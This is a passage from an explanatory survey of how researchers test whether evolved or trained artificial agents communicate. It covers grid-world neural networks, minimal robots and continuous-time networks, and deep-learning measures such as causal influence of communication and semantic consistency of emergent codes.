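| positive | negative | after a sound | when not fed |
| positive | positive | after a sound | when fed |

Grim and colleagues call an individual with two positive weights a communicator. In a community of communicators, an individual that has just fed makes a sound, and its neighbours open their mouths. The food source then lands on an open mouth, and that individual makes a sound in turn.

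The size of a weight matters only for training. After every 100 rounds, each individual compares its score with its neighbours' scores. If any neighbour did better, the individual trains on the responses of the most successful one. Whenever its response to a randomly chosen input differs from that neighbour's, the relevant weight moves by 1 toward the neighbour's response. A weight of +0.5 changes sign after one correction, while a weight of +3.5 needs four. Starting from random weights, communicators eventually took over the grid.

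A communicator's weights give two rules: make a sound when fed, and open your mouth after hearing a sound. These rules don't determine what the sound means. "I was fed" fits the first, and "open your mouth" fits the second. "Food" fits neither directly, but it explains why following the rules is beneficial. With 200 food sources for 4,096 cells, an individual that opens its mouth at random gains about 0.049 points each time on average, slightly less than the 0.05 it loses by doing so. But when a neighbour has just fed, the source that fed it has a one in nine chance of landing on the listener next, so a listener that opens its mouth gains at least 0.06 points on average, after subtracting the 0.05.

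Interpreting the sound as "food" therefore depends on how food moves, which cannot be read from the weights. If every food source moved to a random cell after feeding an agent, communicators with the same weights would still follow the same two rules, but a sound would no longer indicate that food was more likely.

Grim and colleagues next gave each side of the network a bias, a number that it adds before checking whether the total is positive. With biases, the signs of the weights are no longer enough to determine what even a network this small does. If w₁ = 1.5 and the bias is 2.5, the total is 4 after a sound and 1 after silence, so the individual's mouth is always open. If the bias is −0.5 instead, the totals are 1 and −2, and the mouth opens only after a sound. The biases have the same eight possible values as the weights, which gives 4,096 settings and 16 behaviours. Of the 32 combinations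 with a positive w₁, 16 make an individual open its mouth only after a sound, six keep it always open and ten keep it always closed. The other side works in the same way, so 256 of the 4,096 settings (16 × 16) produce a communicator.

Communicators took over again. While they spread, the next most common behaviour was to open the mouth after a sound but make a sound only when not fed. The third most common was to open the mouth after a sound and never make one. All three groups respond to sounds in the same way, so someone who examined only those responses could not tell the communicators from individuals that benefit from their sounds and offer nothing useful in return.

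### Eight weights and two dialects

The next network has eight weights and two sounds, and predators give individuals a second reason to signal. Grim and colleagues put 200 predators in the grid along with 100 food sources. An individual loses 1 point if a predator lands on it while it is not hiding, and hiding subtracts 0.05 points. The network has two separate halves with four weights each. One half connects hearing each sound to both opening the mouth and hiding. The other connects being fed to making either sound, and being hurt to making either sound.

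Eight weights with eight possible values each give 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, settings. Together these settings produce 4,096 behaviours, and Grim and colleagues call only two of them perfect communicators. One makes sound 1 when fed and sound 2 when hurt, opens its mouth after sound 1 and hides after sound 2. The other swaps the two sounds, which is also how the two perfect codes in Lewis's game differ.

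Two inputs now affect each output, so the relative sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs. For the mouth to open whenever the individual hears sound 1 and at no other time, the weight from sound 1 must be positive and larger in size than the weight from sound 2. The sign of the weight from sound 2 doesn't matter. The table gives the totals that reach the mouth in two networks, both with a weight of 3.5 from sound 1.

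| Sounds heard | Weight from sound 2 is +2.5 | Weight from sound 2 is −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 1 |
| Sound 1 only | 1 | 6 |
| Sound 2 only | −1 | −6 |
| Neither | −6 | −1 |

Both individuals open their mouths after sound 1, with or without sound 2, and keep them closed otherwise. But someone who read the weights one at a time would probably say that sound 2 encourages the first individual to open its mouth and discourages the second. For each output, 12 of the 64 possible pairs of weights produce the rule that a given perfect communicator needs, so 12⁴, or 20,736, settings of all the weights give the same communicator.

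A more reliable way to read a network of this size is to run it on every possible combination of inputs, which is how Grim and colleagues describe their larger networks. Each half of a network has four input combinations, with two outputs for each, so 16 binary digits describe everything an individual can do. This in effect turns the network back into a look-up table, and two individuals with the same digits behave identically, however much their weights differ. The method is practical because there are so few inputs. Each additional yes-or-no input to one half would double the number of combinations for that half.

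Grim and colleagues added biases to this network too, which raised the number of behaviours to 38,416 but left only two perfect communicators. In one run both appeared and spread in separate territories, with a shifting border of other strategies between them. A count over the whole grid would have shown each sound occurring with both food and injury, like an ambiguous row in a denotation matrix. The 16 digits show which code each individual uses, and the individuals' positions on the grid show that the two codes are dialects of different communities.

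An individual near the border can respond to the wrong code and open its mouth just as a predator hits it, as Grim, Kokalis and colleagues (2004) point out in *Making Meaning Happen*. They take such errors as a sign that the sounds work more like signals than like a form of perception. They use the model to support a theory of meaning as use, but concede that nothing in it "literally means anything by anything".

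The two sounds have similar wiring but differ in when they can be heard. Among perfect communicators, the food sound can be heard on every round as a source moves from one open mouth to the next. The alarm sounds only on alternate rounds. When a predator hurts an individual, that individual sounds the alarm and its neighbours hide. The predator then hurts nobody, so the next round has no alarm even though the predator is still close by. An observer who translated the alarm as "predator" might wrongly take silence as a sign of safety. The translation "I was hurt" matches the sender's rule exactly, and "hide" matches the receiver's rule equally well.

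### What hidden units change

In the networks so far, every weight runs directly from an input to an output. A hidden unit sits between inputs and outputs, combining several inputs and passing on the result. Grim and colleagues' largest network has one hidden unit for each output and also keeps the direct connections. It has 20 weights and eight biases, which can take any value rather than one of eight. Hidden units make new rules possible, such as opening the mouth after either sound but not after both. There are now 65,536 possible behaviours, but still only two perfect communicators.

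When an agent has a hidden unit, the direct weight from an input can have the opposite sign to that input's overall effect, so reading the direct weight alone can give the opposite of the agent's actual rule. Suppose the direct weight from sound 1 to the mouth is −1, the weight from sound 1 to the hidden unit is +3, the weight from the hidden unit to the mouth is +3, and everything else is zero. The hidden unit squeezes its total into the range from −1 to 1, so after sound 1 its activation is about 0.91. The mouth receives −1 + 3 × 0.91, or about 1.7, and opens. Without sound 1, the total is about −1.7 and the mouth stays closed.

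If we change both +3 weights to −3, the hidden unit's activation after sound 1 is −0.91 instead of 0.91, but the mouth still receives 1.7 and the individual behaves exactly as before. The sign of the activation is as arbitrary as the choice between x and y in Lewis's game, as long as the next weight changes sign with it. Two individuals can therefore share a code while their hidden units respond differently. Grim and colleagues make the same point about training. An individual learns to match its neighbour's responses, so its weights and internal activity need not match too.

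In a model that Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst published in 1995, the hidden units do match, but only because training makes them. As Grim and colleagues describe it, the model has 5 to 15 networks, each of which learns to reproduce its input, one of 12 phases of the moon, as its output. To reproduce all 12, a network needs a different hidden pattern for each. The hidden layer also serves as the network's verbal input and output, so its activation pattern is the signal. Training moves each network's hidden patterns towards those of other networks chosen at random. An observer could read the shared vocabulary by presenting each phase and recording the hidden pattern.

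This match doesn't show that agents need similar internal patterns to communicate. The model also reveals little about what a pattern means beyond the phase it goes with, because the networks never act on the information. Kyle Wagner criticised the model on those grounds in 2000. Grim and colleagues reply that the model comes with a story in which a band of California Indians benefits from moving to the beach to gather shellfish only when the tides are right. But the model doesn't simulate that move, so it can't show whether a pattern means a phase of the moon, a good tide or "time to gather shellfish".

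In *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks* (1998), Cangelosi and Parisi evolved networks that move around a grid, gaining energy from edible mushrooms and losing it from poisonous ones. Each network always detects the direction of the nearest mushroom, but it detects the mushroom's appearance, a string of ten binary digits, only from a neighbouring cell. On each turn, the program picks another network at random and shows it the mushroom's appearance, however far away the mushroom is. This second network emits one of eight signals for the first to use, and gains nothing by doing so. All the inputs pass through the same five hidden units, which control both movement and signalling.

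After 1,000 generations, the networks that could signal had an average energy of more than 250, compared with a little over 150 for networks that could not. To find out how the signaling networks used their signals, Cangelosi and Parisi gave each one a naming test, presenting all 20 mushrooms from four directions and recording the 80 resulting signals. In one run, most individuals used 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones, and populations in other runs settled on different pairs. Unlike a denotation matrix, this test records the sender's signal whether or not a receiver acts on it successfully, so a receiver's lucky guesses can't make the signals look like a code.

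It is less obvious why useful signals evolved when the senders gained nothing. Cangelosi and Parisi attribute this to the hidden units, which affect both eating and signalling. Networks whose hidden patterns differ for edible and poisonous mushrooms can more easily eat the right ones, so selection favours those patterns. Once the patterns are distinct, the signals tend to become distinct too.

A population in which the program ignored all signals supports this explanation. No agent received the signals, so they had no function and selection could not have favoured them for their usefulness. Yet from about generation 450, just as their average energy rose sharply, the networks began to produce different signals for edible and poisonous mushrooms. Around generation 950 the signals became less consistent for a while, with no drop in energy. Cangelosi and Parisi attribute this to random drift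 in the weights between the hidden units and the signals.

In the five runs with useful signals, average energy and signal quality had a correlation of 0.71. This is weaker evidence about the hidden units, because better signals help receivers find food, so the two measures would probably rise together whatever was happening inside the networks. The paper's explanation is about hidden patterns, but its evidence comes from energy and signals. Cangelosi and Parisi refer to separate work in which they inspected the hidden activations directly.

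Suppose such an inspection found that signal 010 produces much the same hidden pattern in a receiver as the sight of an edible mushroom. The signal could be read equally well as "edible mushroom" or "approach", because that pattern also makes the network approach the mushroom and eat it. One pattern can serve for both "edible" and "approach" because a network in this world should approach every edible mushroom and avoid every poisonous one. An experimenter could try to separate the two by adding times when a network should leave edible mushrooms alone, for example because it is already full.

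## Agents whose signals depend on bodies and timing

The agents described so far picked their signals from a list that the experimenter supplied, such as eight symbols or two sounds, so an observer could at least count the signals. Other researchers have evolved robots and simulated bodies without such a list. In *Behavioural coordination structural congruence and entrainment*, Di Paolo had pairs of agents find each other by continuous, noisy sound. In several later experiments, the agents had no signalling channel and could only move and detect how near the other agent was. An observer then has to work out which movements are signals before asking what they mean.

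### Robots with no signalling channel

*Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (Quinn, 2001) describes pairs of simulated robots, each with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. A pair had ten seconds to move 25 cm from its starting point without colliding or leaving sensor range, which was about 5 cm. The robots could move in any direction, as long as both took the same one. The sensors don't show which way a partner is facing, and in the successful runs neither robot had a built-in tendency to lead, so the two had to settle who would lead by interacting.

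Twenty-seven of 30 evolutionary runs solved the task. In the run that Quinn analysed, each robot turns anticlockwise until it nearly faces its partner. The first to do so moves in close and rocks back and forth. Once the second robot has turned far enough, it reverses away and the first follows.

Quinn removed every neuron and connection that had no function, which left four neurons and two sensors, one on the left and one at the front. Because the robot turns anticlockwise, the left sensor usually detects the partner first. If the partner is close enough to saturate this sensor for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses and becomes the leader. The partner's closeness is therefore the signal to back away. If the front sensor becomes active before this happens, the robot moves forward and becomes the follower. From a minority of starting positions, the two robots line up at nearly the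 same time and settle their roles in a more complicated way, which Quinn doesn't analyse.

The same left sensor also makes an approaching robot back off briefly, which prevents collisions. A stationary cylinder at the same distance would presumably saturate the sensor too, so the wiring alone doesn't show whether closeness is a signal or simply something to avoid.

Quinn's case for communication relies on how the behaviour evolved. Between generations 20 and 50, the robots drove straight ahead. By generation 100 they could avoid collisions, but two that met head-on got stuck, edging forwards and backwards. Around generation 110, some robots began to reverse after being close to another for a long time, and the partner, no longer blocked, drove forward behind the reversing robot. So the response existed before any behaviour had evolved to trigger it. Later robots circled when they detected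 nothing, which made such meetings more likely. The full routine took roughly another thousand generations to evolve.

Some researchers question whether this is communication. Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, produced similar movements in agents with a completely different architecture, but could not establish that the agents were communicating. Fox and Bullock (2022), in *Nectar of the Bots*, ask whether Quinn's robots are only coordinating. They also ask what the robots could be communicating about, since the task involves nothing beyond their immediate sensor readings. Later experiments therefore gave one agent something to refer to.

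### Networks that run in continuous time

The later agents mostly use a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, in which neurons feed back into one another and their states change smoothly. Gaul and Izquierdo, in *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science*, give the equation for neuron i as

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + gᵢ s.

Here yᵢ is the neuron's state and dyᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The term −yᵢ pulls the state back towards zero. The sum adds the influence of every neuron j, including neuron i itself. The function σ, which turned weights into probabilities in the one-weight model, converts each neuron's state plus its bias θⱼ into a value between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ determines how strongly that value pushes neuron i, and in which direction. The last term is the sensor reading s multiplied by its weight gᵢ. The time constant τᵢ sets how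 quickly the state changes. Without any input, a state falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in τᵢ units of time, so a neuron with a large time constant keeps traces of past input for longer.

Feedback can preserve a trace of an input indefinitely. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 8 on its connection to itself and a bias of −4. Without sensory input, its state settles at 0.17 if it starts below 4 and at 7.83 if it starts above 4. These resting states are called attractors, and the set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin. If a brief contact pushes the state from 0.17 past 4, the state settles at 7.83 and stays there after the contact ends. The neuron's output has then risen from 0.02 to 0.98, although no weight has changed. Running the network once on every possible input was enough for Grim and colleagues' small networks, but it would not reveal this effect, because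 the response also depends on the network's current state.

### Indicating a place through contact

Fox and Bullock describe a 2008 experiment by Williams, Beer and Gasser in which a sender and a receiver move around a ring. The receiver has to end up at a target whose location only the sender can sense. At first the sender pushed and pulled the receiver to the target, or stopped beside it and waited. To prevent this, the experimenters confined the sender to a quarter of the ring and put the targets elsewhere. With four targets, the agents evolved four distinct patterns of movement, which the experimenters compared to words. An observer could still list these patterns and their targets in a table. With ten targets, however, the agents evolved signals that generalised across the whole range of locations.

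In 2017 Jorge Campos and Tom Froese moved the task to a straight line and gave both agents the same three-neuron network. Fox and Bullock repeated this version. Both agents start between 0 and 0.3, and the target lies between 0.5 and 1. The sender can't go beyond 0.3. Each agent senses its own position and has a contact sensor, which reads 1 if the other agent is within 0.4 and 0 if not. The receiver has 300 units of time to reach the target.

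Most runs scored 0.95 or more out of 1, compared with 0.816 for a receiver that ignores the sender and always heads for the average target location. In the best network, both agents first move outwards until the sender reaches its limit and they lose contact, which cancels the effect of their random starting positions. They then turn back towards the origin, then again towards the target. The sender times its last turn according to the target's location, and this changes when the two regain contact. The receiver finished within 0.05 of the target in 99.2 per cent of trials.

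The time of renewed contact had a correlation of −0.9959 with the target's location. In a second network, the total duration of contact had a correlation of −0.9892 with the location. A denotation matrix with one row for "contact" and one for "no contact" would miss the first code if it recorded only whether each occurred in a trial, because both occur in every trial. Each point in the correlations averages 100 trials with different starting positions, so the correlations measure how closely average timing follows the target and slightly overstate how reliable the codes are in a single trial.

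Fox and Bullock conclude that the communication is a continuous interaction spread over time, with no single event that delivers the target's location. Removing the sender at any time before the last loss of contact tended to make the receiver less accurate. They also found that the sharp corners in plots of the neurons' states, which look like decisions, occur when the sender reaches its limit or the agents lose contact.

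It is also unclear whether the contact refers to the target's position or to how the receiver should move now. "The target is at 0.8" seems a natural translation, but Fox and Bullock point out that the receiver only has to set off at a speed that brings it to the target as the trial ends. Running the trial for longer would help to separate the two readings, since a receiver that got only a speed from the contact would go past the target.

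Campos and Froese (2019), in *From embodied interaction to compositional referential communication*, extended the task to two dimensions. The duration of the interaction varied with the distance to the target, and its angle varied with the angle to the target, so the code has two parts, like the honeybee's dance.

### When both agents send and receive

Fox and Bullock's own task has two targets, one on each side of the starting point. Each agent senses only one of them, and both agents must go to whichever is farther away. Neither can tell from its own reading whether its target is the farther one, so they have to combine what they sense. Solutions to this task were much harder to evolve. Across 20 runs the median best score was close to 0.6, though some networks reached 0.9.

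The obvious interpretation of one successful network was that its agents exchange information, decide and then act. The agents moved together for about 120 units of time, then one either turned towards its own target or kept following its partner. Its position at that moment predicted which it would do.

Fox and Bullock rejected this reading after plotting the agents' paths for target pairs across the whole range. By about time 50, the paths differed according to which side had the farther target. The position at time 120 predicted the outcome because the agents were already well on their way to it. The agents start in the same place with identical neural states, and their sensors have no noise, so tiny differences in movement can reflect the distances to their targets. The agent that senses the farther target comes to lead, and the other follows. But "leader" and "follower" don't fully describe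 their roles, because removing either agent makes the other less successful.

### Lesions and phase portraits

Gaul and Izquierdo analysed the internal workings of such an agent more closely. In their task, the sender passes a target on a ring, which is either a single post or a pair of posts. The program then removes the target and introduces the receiver. After the two agents interact, the program removes the sender and places the receiver between a single post and a pair. The receiver must end up at the kind of target the sender passed. Both agents have the same five-neuron network, with the motors swapped, and one sensor that registers the distance to the closest object but not its direction. Of 176 evolved populations, 16 solved the task.

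Gaul and Izquierdo began their analysis of one successful pair with lesions, disabling neurons to see whether behaviour changed. Disabling two of the five made no noticeable difference. They then fixed a third at full output, leaving only the two that drive the motors. The state of a two-neuron network can be plotted as a point on a plane, and a phase portrait shows how the state changes from each point. Without sensory input, this network has two attractors. The agent moves fast at one and slowly in the opposite direction at the other.

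Even a weak sensor reading removes the fast attractor, so during a contact the state drifts towards the slow one. If the contact ends before the state crosses the boundary between the two basins, the agent keeps moving fast. But its state is closer to the boundary and stays there for some time, because the network changes very slowly in that region. The effects of repeated contacts therefore accumulate. A sender that has passed a single post keeps moving fast and crosses the receiver three times, which leaves the receiver's state near the boundary. A sender that has passed a pair slows down, and the receiver's state ends up farther from the boundary.

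Gaul and Izquierdo object to saying that the sender "tells" the receiver which target to find and the receiver then "recognises" it, because a receiver whose state is near the boundary can't tell a single post from a pair. Crossing either one pushes its state over the boundary, so it slows down and turns back. If it crossed the single post, it is already at the target. If it crossed the pair, turning back takes it across the pair again, which returns the network to the fast side. The receiver then turns, crosses the pair a third time and continues until it slows down near the single post. It reaches the right place because of this sequence of movements and contacts, even though its state when it first met the posts didn't distinguish them. When the receiver is in another state, meeting a partner has the same effect on it as meeting a single post.

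Gaul and Izquierdo chose this pair because its network could be reduced to two neurons, so the other 15 solutions may work differently. This one case still shows that an agent can pass a recognition test without having an internal state at the critical moment that performs the recognition.

### Replaying a partner

A recording can show whether a receiver needs a live sender. The experimenter records the sender's movements in a successful trial and plays them back to the receiver, so the movements no longer respond to what the receiver does. If the simulation has no noise and the receiver starts exactly as before, it will repeat its original behaviour because its input is the same. The test is therefore informative only if something changes, such as the receiver's starting position. If a live pair succeeds from the new position but the receiver fails with the recording, the original signal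 depended on the sender adjusting to the receiver.

In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of simulated robots that could move and emit sound. They used the entropy of each robot's neural activity over time to measure its complexity. In one pair, the scaled values were 0.7568 and 0.8763 when both robots were live. When one robot became a "ghost" that played back its earlier behaviour, the other's entropy fell to 0.4712. The starting conditions or the input must have differed slightly between the two trials, because otherwise the live robot would have repeated its earlier behaviour. Entropy fell with a ghost partner in most of the pairs they tested.

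These robots evolved to have complex neural activity and had nothing to refer to, so the result can't show that reference requires a live partner. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) studied agents that could distinguish a live partner from a recording of identical movements, and suggested that this ability depends on the ongoing interaction and doesn't require a complex mechanism within one agent to integrate past information.

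Removing the sender, as Fox and Bullock did, is a coarser test for referential agents because it shows that the receiver needs the contact, but not whether the sender must respond to the receiver. In the one-way task, a recording of the sender might work quite well, because both agents cancel the effect of their starting positions before the sender indicates the target. In the two-way task, a recording would often fail, because an agent recorded while following its partner to the left would still go left even when its own target, on the right, was now the farther one.

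Measuring information over time can show when the receiver's state begins to depend on the target. The experimenter runs many trials and calculates, at each moment, the mutual information between the target's location and the state of an agent's neurons. Fox and Bullock plotted neural states for six target locations, keeping everything else the same. The receiver's states were identical at first, carrying 0 bits about the target, and later separated. If the six locations are equally likely and the states become fully distinct, the information reaches log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. With continuous states, the result also depends on how finely the experimenter divides them. Candadai and colleagues' entropy differs from mutual information because it measures how varied the activity is, regardless of whether it corresponds to anything.

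### Does the reference belong to the pair?

The title of Campos and Froese's 2017 paper calls referential communication "a collective property of a brain-body-environment-body-brain system". In a later paper, they prefer to call what the agents do "interactive mindshaping" rather than the transfer of informational content. The argument for this view is that the signal exists only between the agents, because the time of contact depends on both agents' positions and so isn't contained in either network.

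Candadai and colleagues add a mathematical reason why studying an agent alone cannot reveal everything it does with a partner. A two-neuron CTRNN in isolation can only settle to a fixed point or repeat a cycle. Their paired robots, with two interneurons each, produced activity that never repeated, which requires at least three changing variables. A follow-up, *Shrunken Social Brains?*, found that two-neuron agents with a partner had higher-dimensional activity than three-neuron agents alone.

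But both agents can be inspected. Fox and Bullock hold that a sufficiently detailed dynamical analysis can in principle give a complete causal account of the evolved behaviour. In the one-way task, eight numbers change during a trial: the states of six neurons and the positions of two bodies. Together with the target's location, the equations and the sensor rules, they determine everything that happens. The coupling is part of the mechanism, and anyone with the program can examine it.

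This reply seems right about behaviour. An observer of Lewis's game also had to look at both agents, but these pairs don't always divide into a sender's rule, a signal and a receiver's rule. That division works fairly well for Quinn's robots, because closeness saturates a sensor and a known circuit responds. It doesn't work for the agents in the two-way task, because each agent's movement is part of the other's input at every step.

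Two agents can jointly produce a contact that indicates the target to only one of them, so a shared signal does not imply that reference belongs to the pair. Fox and Bullock go further, arguing that the full dynamical account does not need symbols or representations and contains nothing that would clearly count as one for the agents themselves. They also find no way to distinguish "the target is at x" from "go to x". They still call the behaviour referential communication, but their definition depends on what the behaviour evolved to do, which the equations for a single trial leave out.

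## Whether trained agents use the information their signals carry

Fox and Bullock could remove a sender partway through a trial and see whether the receiver still found the target. Deep-learning researchers need a similar test, because a trained network can produce signals that closely match its situation while its partner ignores them. Researchers can't detect this by counting how often each signal occurs in each situation.

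### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its signals depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if at least one signal would make it behave differently than it would with no signal.

Mutual information measures positive signalling. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

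I(m; s) = H(m) − H(m | s),

where m is the signal, s is what the sender has experienced so far, and H(m | s) is the uncertainty about the signal that remains once we know s. A related measure, speaker consistency, replaces s with the sender's own next act. It suits games in which an agent might announce what it is about to do.

For positive listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The experimenter freezes a round of the game, gives the receiver each possible signal in turn, and records the probability of each act. For one round,

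CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | o, m) log₂ [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)].

Here o is everything the receiver observes apart from the signal, p(a | o, m) is the probability of act a after signal m, p(m) is the weight on signal m, and p(a | o) is the weighted average of p(a | o, m) over all signals. The experimenter then averages the result over many rounds. If changing the signal never changes the probabilities, every logarithm is 0 and so is the CIC.

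The published algorithm weights each signal by the sender's probability of sending it in that round. If a sender always emits x in situation A, y gets no weight, and the CIC is 0 however closely the receiver attends to signals. Weighting the signals equally avoids this problem but also tests signals the sender would never emit in that situation.

Suppose the sender in the two-situation game follows A→x, B→y, but the receiver can see the situation for itself and ignores the signal.

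| Situation | Signal sent | Receiver's act after x | Receiver's act after y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | a | a |
| B | y | b | b |

Every x occurs in situation A and every y in situation B, so the signal carries 1 bit about the situation. Every x also comes before act a and every y before act b, so the signal carries 1 bit about the receiver's act. The pair always succeeds, but the last two columns are identical, so the CIC is 0.

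Measures based only on observing the pair can't detect this. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures positive listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's acts from the messages it receives. For the receiver in the table, such a classifier would be right every time.

Observation can also fail to show that a receiver uses the signals it gets. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that truthfully announces its act and a receiver that picks the best reply. The payoffs change at random every round, so the best reply to the same announcement varies. Over many rounds, the mutual information between signal and reply is 0, although the receiver relies on every signal. The CIC detects this reliance because it compares signals within a round.

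A high CIC shows that signals affect what the receiver does, but not that the effect is useful. For example, the mismatched pair in Lewis's game, whose receiver always does the wrong thing, has a CIC of 1 bit with equal weights. Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of making acts depend on signals are unhelpful. They reward agents for signalling and listening early in training, but only to get them to start using the channel.

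### Informative signals that the receiver ignores

In Lowe and colleagues' experiment, two neural networks each choose from two, four or eight acts, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices. Their interests overlap only partly. Before acting, each network sends the other a signal chosen from a set of four, six or ten, depending on the size of the game. Both networks can see both sets of payoffs.

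The networks did not learn to signal when the payoffs were the same every round. When the program drew new payoffs each round, a network's signal began to predict that network's next act. The table gives speaker consistency in natural-log units, so a signal that perfectly predicted which of two equally likely acts would follow would score 0.69.

| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
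| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets a random signal instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Signal output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for signals and acts | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The second row shows that the signals had no role in the game. The program replaced every signal with a random one before the other network received it, yet the original signals predicted the sender's acts about as well as before. Rewards also barely changed, averaging 1.43 with real signals and 1.42 with random ones in the two-act game.

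The CIC results supported the same conclusion. The CIC was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89.3 per cent of two-act games and 99.9 per cent of eight-act games. The formula implies a minimum of 0, but the reported minimum for four signals is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. The minimums for six and ten signals follow the same pattern, so only the distance above the minimum is informative. In the two-act game the average was 1.408, only 0.022 above the four-signal minimum.

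Lowe and colleagues trace the signals to the networks' shared hidden layers, much as Cangelosi and Parisi did for their mushroom-eating networks. The hidden layers form different patterns for different acts, and even untrained signal weights tend to turn those patterns into different signals. In a test of this explanation, shown in the last row of the table, giving signals and acts separate networks removed most of the effect.

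The receivers had little reason to use the signals because they could already see their partner's payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict the partner's action, adding the partner's signal hardly improved the predictions. The result is less applicable to referential games, where the receiver can learn which object the sender saw only from the signal, and where Lowe and colleagues accept success as adequate evidence of communication. The risk of wrongly inferring communication is greater when agents also move around, see the same things or share a history.

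### Removing a signal and replacing it

Removing a channel is a simple way to test whether agents benefit from it. Lowe and colleagues advise against removing it after training, since a network may fail only because silence is an unfamiliar input. They recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) reports such a comparison on the RedBlueDoors task. The channel raised the average reward by 0.807 for agents that had to transmit a learned summary of their observations, but made no clear difference for agents trained on reward alone (−0.030, with an uncertainty of 0.155). Such a gain shows that the channel is useful, but not what any particular signal contributes.

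Shuffling signals between rounds is more informative, because the receiver still gets a familiar input. In a game designed for this test, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) found that a receiver chose correctly 99.9 per cent of the time with the true signal, 50.3 per cent with a shuffled one and 50.0 per cent with none. Changing only the signal shifted the probability of the receiver's act by 0.998 on average. The paper concludes that the symbols influence the receiver's decisions, but not that they are "meaningful" in any richer sense.

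Removing a message and swapping it for another can give different answers about whether the receiver uses the information it carries. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied large language models that pass each other internal states instead of text. They compared a receiver's accuracy when it got no message, the sender's message about the current problem, or the sender's message about a different problem from the same test. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two models, in percentage points.

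| Test | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another problem | Further effect of the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

On school mathematics, receiving any message lowered accuracy, but content about the current problem recovered most of the loss, so the messages seem useless if we look only at the total effect. On competition mathematics, messages raised accuracy, but more than half of the gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. These experiments were small, with 100 problems in the first test and 60 in the second, and both effects on school mathematics reversed direction in a larger model.

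Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write its own message using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the sender's message did no better than the receiver's own (a difference of −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero). A receiver can therefore use the information in a message even when it could have worked out that information alone.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested language-model agents that exchanged numbers before playing strategic games, checking whether each receiver's decisions were associated with a summary of the numbers it got. In one comparison, the researchers found an association in 28 of 117 cases when agents generated the numbers and in 3 of 53 when the numbers were noise, about the rate expected by chance. This is good evidence that merely receiving numbers doesn't create the association, but weaker evidence that the numbers cause the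 decisions, because in repeated games the agents' shared history could influence both. Swapping numbers between rounds with the same history would help show whether the numbers affect decisions.

### Success with arbitrary categories

Even when a receiver depends on every signal, the situations that share a signal may have nothing else in common. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves that whether an optimal code can group unrelated situations under one signal depends on the task. In discrimination, the receiver picks the sender's input from a set of candidates, as in a referential game. In reconstruction, it sees no candidates and must reproduce the input from the signal alone, and the loss is the squared distance between the reproduction and the original.

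They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same signal are, on average, closer together than two random inputs. Treating each input X as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, the condition is

Σₘ P(m) Var[X | m] < Var[X],

where P(m) is how often the sender uses signal m and Var[X | m] is the variance of the inputs that share it.

In reconstruction, the receiver does best by outputting the average of all the inputs that share the signal. The expected loss then equals the left side of the inequality. An optimal code minimizes this loss, so it must be consistent if the sender can produce at least one consistent code.

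In discrimination with two candidates, a receiver that knows the code has to guess only when both candidates have the same signal. If the program draws the candidates independently, both have signal m with probability P(m)², so the loss depends only on Σ P(m)². This sum is smallest when all signals are equally common, regardless of which inputs share a signal.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are two signals and four equally likely inputs: 0, 1, 10 and 11.

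| Inputs with signal x | Inputs with signal y | Success in discrimination | Average squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0, 11 | 1, 10 | 75% | 25.25 |

Both codes are optimal for discrimination. But under the second code, if the receiver has to reproduce the input, its best guess is 5.5 after either signal, the same as with no signal. An observer would find nothing that 0 and 11 have in common except their signal.

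The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any rule, including an arbitrary list of which inputs go with which signal. Real networks find some rules easier to learn than others. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and tested whether they could pick the right one from 41 candidates. Agents trained to discriminate between pictures were right 62.0 per cent of the time. For agents trained to reconstruct the picture, the candidate closest to their copy counted as their choice, and it was right 31.6 per cent of the time.

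The order reversed for consistency. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the pictures among the signals, keeping the number of pictures per signal the same. The variance within signals was 48 per cent below this baseline after reconstruction training and 18 per cent below it after discrimination training. For handwritten digits, the figures were 64 and 31 per cent. So discrimination training produced codes that were more consistent than chance, although nothing in its objective required consistency. This doesn't contradict the proof, which shows only that success doesn't guarantee consistency.

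The result also depends on what counts as similar. Two pictures of the same digit can differ in many pixels. In a third form of training, the wrong candidates always showed a different digit from the target. The resulting signals improved most over their baseline at separating digits, but their pixel variance was only 24 per cent below the baseline. A consistency score supports a claim about the chosen distance measure, which may not match the kind of similarity people care about.

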